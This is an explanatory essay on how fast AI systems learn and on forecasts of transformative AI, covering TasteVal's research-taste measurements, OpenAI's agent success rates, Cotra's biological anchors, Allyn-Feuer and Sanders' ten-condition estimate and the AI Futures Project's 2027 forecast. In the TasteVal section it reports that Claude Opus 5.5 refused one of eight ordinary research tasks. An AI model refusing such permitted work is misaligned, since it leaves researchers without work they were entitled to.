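Patel expects the economics to change dramatically once models can learn on the job. Copies of a model could work in every profession and combine what they learned, so one AI might become superintelligent without further improvement in algorithms. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that combining this learning may not be easy, because an accounting model and a therapy model would have changed their parameters in different directions. Written notes are easier to combine. When Tablan and colleagues gave Sonnet 5's notes to Mistral Large, Mistral's success rate rose by 22 points. Sonnet 5's success rate rose by 7 points when it used Mistral's notes.

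### Choosing experiments

AI research is a demanding test of learning on the job because researchers have to decide what to try next from results nobody has seen before. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models do this. Their eight tasks are open-ended problems such as training a small language model or predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the real tasks secret but published a similar one, in which the researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion in a collection of raw web text in nine languages. The aim is to train a small network that predicts new text as accurately as possible.

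The model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computation. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. The measure is

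compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach a score / model's hours to reach the same score

where the score is the final result of whichever did worse. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a result that a model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This was a strict standard because it compared the model's average performance with the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results have improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' every 14.6 months.

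In a sense, this measures sample efficiency, with hours of experiments as the experience, and Opus 5.5 already learns faster than the experts by that measure. But the limit on computation doesn't include the model's own thinking, just as ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count thinking between moves. An older model, Opus 5.0, used its experiments more efficiently when it generated more text between them, so extra computation can replace some real experience, as it did for the Atari agents.

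People were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The tasks also give the researcher a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried these harder versions.

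TasteVal doesn't test how well a model chooses problems, which is a large part of good research. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tries to measure this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, checking whether a model prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers. But researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only about 77 per cent of the time, so it is hard to say what a perfect choice would be.

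### Research tasks completed without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimates of how often agents completed everyday work inside the company without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

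These increases show that agents are becoming more useful, though part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to give them rather than from better models. In a survey of 101 people, the typical respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

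Agents seem to contribute less to the ideas behind new models, though this may be changing. OpenAI staff complained about the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas in GPT-6 Astra that staff were asked about. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

### Could automated researchers close the gap?

Patel says AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. A slow learner could in principle design a fast one, because AI research suits the methods that already work. Companies have plenty of examples of AI research, they can run many copies of their models, and a computer can score many of the experiments. Brains also show that much more efficient learning is possible.

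One early example is the Qiushi Engine, whose BabyLM model narrowly led the leaderboard. Evidence also suggests that AI already speeds up research more generally. According to The Rundown AI, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, mostly because of AI assistance. But faster progress doesn't mean that models need less data.

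Replying to Patel's post on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt predicted that companies would fully automate AI research before their models learned on the job as efficiently as the best people. Greenblatt sees no fundamental difference between human learning and reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at telling whether they have done something well and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both.

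Greenblatt also estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 calculations in a lifetime. A training run of 10^27 calculations uses as much computation as more than 3,000 lifetimes, so an AI that could learn as efficiently as a person, with the same amount of computation as a brain, would quickly become far more capable than any person. Greenblatt therefore expects human-level sample efficiency either to come late or to need much more computation than the brain uses.

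The most obvious objection is that current models may not be inventive enough. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions from 18 models by originality. Most adjusted a known method or combined several, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts found no new components either. If human learning depends on an undiscovered algorithm, as Byrnes believes, automated researchers like these might spend years refining the wrong methods. However, the human experts' submissions didn't contain any inventions either. A researcher with forty hours on one chip has little reason to take risks, so TasteVal can't show whether models can make a major discovery.

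Another objection is that people may remain a bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues to find out when algorithmic progress could sustain itself, with each improvement speeding up research enough to produce the next. In a fully automated laboratory, progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham's team considers plausible. It would not if a third of research spending still went to human researchers and more than about 30 per cent went to experiments. People may also have to check a great deal of work. After OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others on the same day.

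Experiments on learning can also be slow. As in StarCraft, extra copies can't replace successive rounds of learning, so if an algorithm is meant to learn a job over six months, ten successive rounds of testing would take five years. Researchers could use shorter tests in most rounds, such as the five-level tasks in *Continual Learning Exam*, but they would have to check whether an agent that learns well over five assignments also learns well over six months.

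## Forecasts that put a number on the gap

If automated researchers closed the gap in learning speed, AI could take over most human work much sooner. Several forecasters have tried to express the gap as a date or a probability. Some assume that slow learning increases the computing power needed to train a model, because the model needs more experience. Others treat it as an obstacle that someone must remove before AI can take over most human work.

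### The length of a lesson

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody would be willing to pay for it. Her main method multiplies three numbers:

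C = F × H × D

C is the total number of calculations in training, F is the number of calculations the model does per second of experience, and D is the number of samples it learns from. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience in each sample, or more exactly, how much experience it takes on average to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets the answer almost at once, while somebody learning to run a company may wait a year to find out whether a decision was right.

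Suppose the model does 10^15 calculations a second, a middle estimate for the brain, and needs 10^14 samples, about one per synapse. (Cotra calculated D from the size of the network, and 10^14 is only a round number for illustration.)

Horizon of one second: 10^15 × 1 × 10^14 = 10^29 calculations

Horizon of one year: 10^15 × (3.2 × 10^7) × 10^14 = 3.2 × 10^36 calculations

For comparison, training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 calculations, assuming each of its 200,000 chips did 10^15 useful calculations a second for a month. The one-second version would take 200 times as many, and the one-year version more than 6 billion times as many.

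D reflects how sample-efficient the model is assumed to be. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so the one-second version assumes that the model needs 100,000 times as much experience as a person. In the one-year version, the model needs 10^14 years of experience, over 3 trillion times as much as the thirty-year-old has had. Yet people learn to run companies with at most a few dozen year-long lessons, partly because they can use what they learned from shorter ones.

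AI models seem able to do this too. Pretraining still consists of predicting the next token, but by October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks contributed to that, but nobody had to train the whole model on samples three hours long, which would have multiplied the computation by about 10,000. So the evidence favours the shorter horizons, at least for work that takes hours, but it is of little use in judging skills that people learn from results a year later. Cotra has moved in the same direction, and in 2022 she brought her median date for transformative AI forward to about 2040, from about 2050 in the original report.

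### A lifetime as a training run

Cotra also made a simpler estimate, the lifetime anchor. A brain that does 10^15 calculations a second for 30 years does about 10^24 in total. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes (2021) reports that Cotra put the cost of that much computation at about $10 million in 2019. DeepMind had already used a tenth as much computation to train AlphaStar.

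Cotra thought this was too little and multiplied it by a penalty centred on 1,000, which gives 10^27. One reason was that many AI models already needed far more data than a person gets in a lifetime. Another was that human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. By one comparison, they take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run.

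Even with the penalty, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast. It implied that a company could probably have trained a transformative model already for between $30 million and $1 billion, which many companies could afford, but none had done it. The estimate also seemed to require a horizon of only 1 to 10 seconds, and she expected the most important skills to need longer ones.

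Byrnes objects that companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has found. For the sake of argument, Byrnes assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually understand it. If so, the companies' failure to build transformative AI shows only that the known algorithms aren't good enough. Nor can the new algorithm's data needs be estimated from those of current models, because a program that learned as the brain does would presumably need about as little data as the brain.

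Byrnes also thinks the penalty counts the same inefficiency twice. The estimate of 10^15 calculations a second already makes the machine about 10,000 times less efficient than the brain, since computers would use roughly 200 kilowatts to simulate a brain that runs on 20 watts. Byrnes would set the penalty well below one, because programmers wouldn't have to imitate every neuron. If a circuit of 30 neurons only sends a wave round and round, one line of code that calculates a sine can replace it. On these assumptions, Byrnes gives at least a 25 per cent chance that companies could train such systems for under $10 million within ten years of discovering the algorithm.

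Training runs have since gone far past 10^24 calculations. Grok 4's was about 500 times as large, which is half the central estimate that includes Cotra's penalty, and AI has not yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra was therefore right that the algorithms people have now need more than a brain's worth of computation. This doesn't refute Byrnes's argument, which concerns a different algorithm that hasn't been discovered, but the argument is very hard to test because another year without the discovery doesn't count against it.

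### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest about the future of AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They counted AI as transformative only if it could do nearly all valuable work for no more than a person costs, which they put at $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions for reaching that point by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

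| Condition | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry makes enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
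| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten together | 0.4% |

They define learning faster as taking less calendar time, not needing less experience, so AlphaStar would qualify. They worry that people learn most valuable skills in sequence, over 20 to 30 years, with each attempt building on the last. An AI chef that learns from each soufflé before baking the next can't bake a hundred any faster than a human chef can. Even if researchers had an algorithm as good as the brain's by 2043, the first fully trained AI chemists and lawyers might not be ready until 2073.

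Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe three ways to avoid the wait, but doubt that any would work across a whole economy. Developers could simulate the jobs, but there are too many. They could record huge numbers of people at work, but in games, programs that practised against themselves did better than programs trained on even the largest collections of human play. They could also have many machines practise at the same time and share what they learn, but the machines would still need successive rounds of learning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think 40 per cent might be too generous.

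The 60 per cent for robots depends mostly on cost and scale. The forecast allowed $10 of the $25 an hour for the robot's body. A body that lasted 20,000 hours could therefore cost up to $200,000, which seemed achievable. But doing 8 per cent of the world's work would take about 40 million new robots a year, and Tesla took 13 years from the launch of its first car to make a million cars in one year.

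### Is it fair to multiply?

Multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. If each of ten conditions has a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is only 35 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit this, and say their method would be unfair if they had overlooked other routes to the same result or failed to adjust the later probabilities for success at the earlier steps. They believe they avoided both mistakes, because their conditions don't assume any particular kind of algorithm and they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does.

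Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's adjustments for earlier success still look too small. If AI could learn any job faster than people, companies could put millions of AI engineers to work on chips, robots and factories. Suppose this raised the probabilities for robots and for chips and electricity to 90 per cent each, and the probability for running costs to 60 per cent, while the other seven stayed the same. The result would be 4.4 per cent, eleven times their estimate. Some of their adjustments do lower the estimate, because they expect governments to be more likely to regulate, or even to go to war, as AGI approaches.

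Some of the ten conditions may also be unnecessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who think AI could transform the world without robots to replace that 60 per cent with 100. Setting both learning speed and robots to 100 per cent raises their forecast to only 1.7 per cent, so these two conditions aren't the main reason it is so low.

AI has done better since 2023 than they expected. Their examples of tasks that AI had failed to master included walking and driving. Figure's humanoid robot now walks with a controller trained in simulation, and Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Developers have used all three ways round sequential learning, including recordings of people for household robots. But a robot that completes 56 per cent of its chores in unfamiliar homes is still far from doing most physical work, and nobody makes close to 40 million robots a year.

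Their estimate of running costs has fared worst. They thought a human-level AI would need roughly as much computation as a brain, which they put at 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, and calculated that running one would have cost about $1 million an hour in 2023. Claude Opus 5.5 now designs AI experiments more efficiently than the best human attempts, for $282 per attempt. This is one skill out of thousands, and the hardest ones may cost more, but it shows that AI can do at least some expert work with far less computation than they estimated.

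### Opposite conclusions from slow learning

Bouchard's forecast is even lower, although it covers a shorter period. In November 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and perhaps under 1 in 10,000. Bouchard thinks general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from very little data, so AlphaStar's enormous amount of practice is a central part of the case. By that definition, AI could automate a great deal of work by brute force and still not be AGI.

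Bouchard also claimed that AI couldn't learn from video in anything like the way language models learn from text. Two months before Bouchard wrote, Dreamer 4 had already learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play, and robots have since learned household chores largely from recordings of people. Bouchard was partly right, because video models still have trouble keeping track of hidden objects, but this no longer looks like a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

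Another claim was that language models had not produced one correct new idea in any academic field, despite trillions of tokens of output. That is no longer true, since AI models have solved open problems in mathematics. Bouchard also argued that an AI can't do research if it can't adapt from a small amount of data, but models now choose some experiments better than experts do. The argument that AI learns whole professions too slowly has held up much better.

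The forecast has six years left to run, but it allows for almost no chance that its reasoning is mistaken. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole argument is wrong, and a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2032 in that case, then the overall probability is at least 1 in 500, twice Bouchard's upper limit.

Byrnes also thinks today's AI lacks something fundamental, but expects the missing algorithm to need very little hardware. In a 2025 passage that Knoche quotes, Byrnes guesses that human-level AI running at human speed will need "something like one consumer gaming GPU" (graphics card), even to train it from scratch. Byrnes later explained that this guess rests mainly on an estimate of how much computation the brain does, rather than on sample efficiency.

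A good gaming card might do 10^14 useful calculations a second. At that rate, the 10^24 calculations in Cotra's lifetime anchor would take more than 300 years. To learn as fast as a growing child on that card, an algorithm could use only a tenth of the calculations Cotra estimates. To finish in one year, it could use only about a three-hundredth. Neither is absurd if, as Byrnes believes, most of what neurons do is a roundabout way of doing much simpler calculations.

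Knoche replies that methods which save data usually need more computing power. EfficientZero V2's imagined practice and the extra documents in synthetic bootstrapped pretraining both take additional computation. Knoche expects the easy improvements, which save both data and computation, to run out. Training a human-level AI would then need at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best gaming card, though the finished model might run on a single card.

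Knoche also doubts that the brain has a better method for adjusting its connections than today's AI does. Researchers have proposed several methods that real neurons could carry out, but these are designed for slow, noisy cells that can't easily coordinate across the whole brain. So far, they do worse on computer chips than the usual methods. Copying human curiosity is more promising. Agent57, an AI agent that gets rewards for finding new situations, beat the human standard on all 57 games in an Atari test set, including Montezuma's Revenge. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to tune people's other drives, and Knoche thinks developers would have to use computing power to reproduce them.

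Knoche's examples are mostly sound, except for training on cellular automata. Knoche cites it as a method that saves both text and computing power, but that gain disappeared in the better-tuned network of Stern and colleagues. Looped transformers are a better example, though they save only a little text. But a pattern among known methods can't rule out an unknown method that breaks it, and the brain may be an exception. Whether it is depends on how much computation the brain does, and the forecasters' estimates of this differ by a factor of up to 10 million.

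| Source of the estimate | Brain's calculations per second | Total over 30 years | Relative to Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, if one gaming card is enough | 10^14 | 10^23 | 1/5,000 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10^15 | 10^24 | 1/500 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | 10^29 to 10^30 | 200 to 2,000 times |

If either of the first two rows is right, the brain uses little data and little computation, and it must be possible to train AI with much less of both. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right, the brain needs little data because it does a huge amount of computation on it, which would fit Knoche's argument. The disagreement is partly about neuroscience, so better learning curves for AI models won't settle it.

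### Automated researchers in 2027

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). By the group's definition, this is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

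Their most important evidence was METR's study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR found that the combined score of Anthropic's models on a large set of tests had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 before. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 1.9-fold speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about question difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

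METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty per cent of 0.9 is roughly 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. They then used several methods to work out what this meant for the future. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
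|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

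These methods extrapolate from how useful AI already is in research, without using a ratio between human and machine learning speed, so slow learning affects the forecasts only if it shows up as slower progress. That approach is reasonable for AI research, which suits even a slow learner, but riskier for the forecast about all white-collar work, which includes learning the habits and procedures of individual companies. METR's tests mostly have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, so a doubling of progress on them may not mean a doubling on that kind of work.

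In the group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), the gap narrows in September 2027, after AI has already taken over much of the research. Greenblatt predicts the same order of events. One objection to the scenario is that AI may not be inventive enough to find a better way of learning.

The group has moved its dates later and then earlier. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were later. In December 2025 a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised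 to about 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little change and said they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's figures implied a speed-up that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance. The three forecasters had underestimated AI by a wide margin.

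The new dates also depend heavily on one company's data. Outsiders can't check METR's finding that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, because Anthropic redacted the details. METR stressed that its figure of 80 per cent for AI's share of the speed-up was very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues write that METR wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. At 1.3, with AI's share unchanged, AI would contribute a speed-up of 1.24 instead of 1.7. The forecast applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and its authors are urging companies to begin one.
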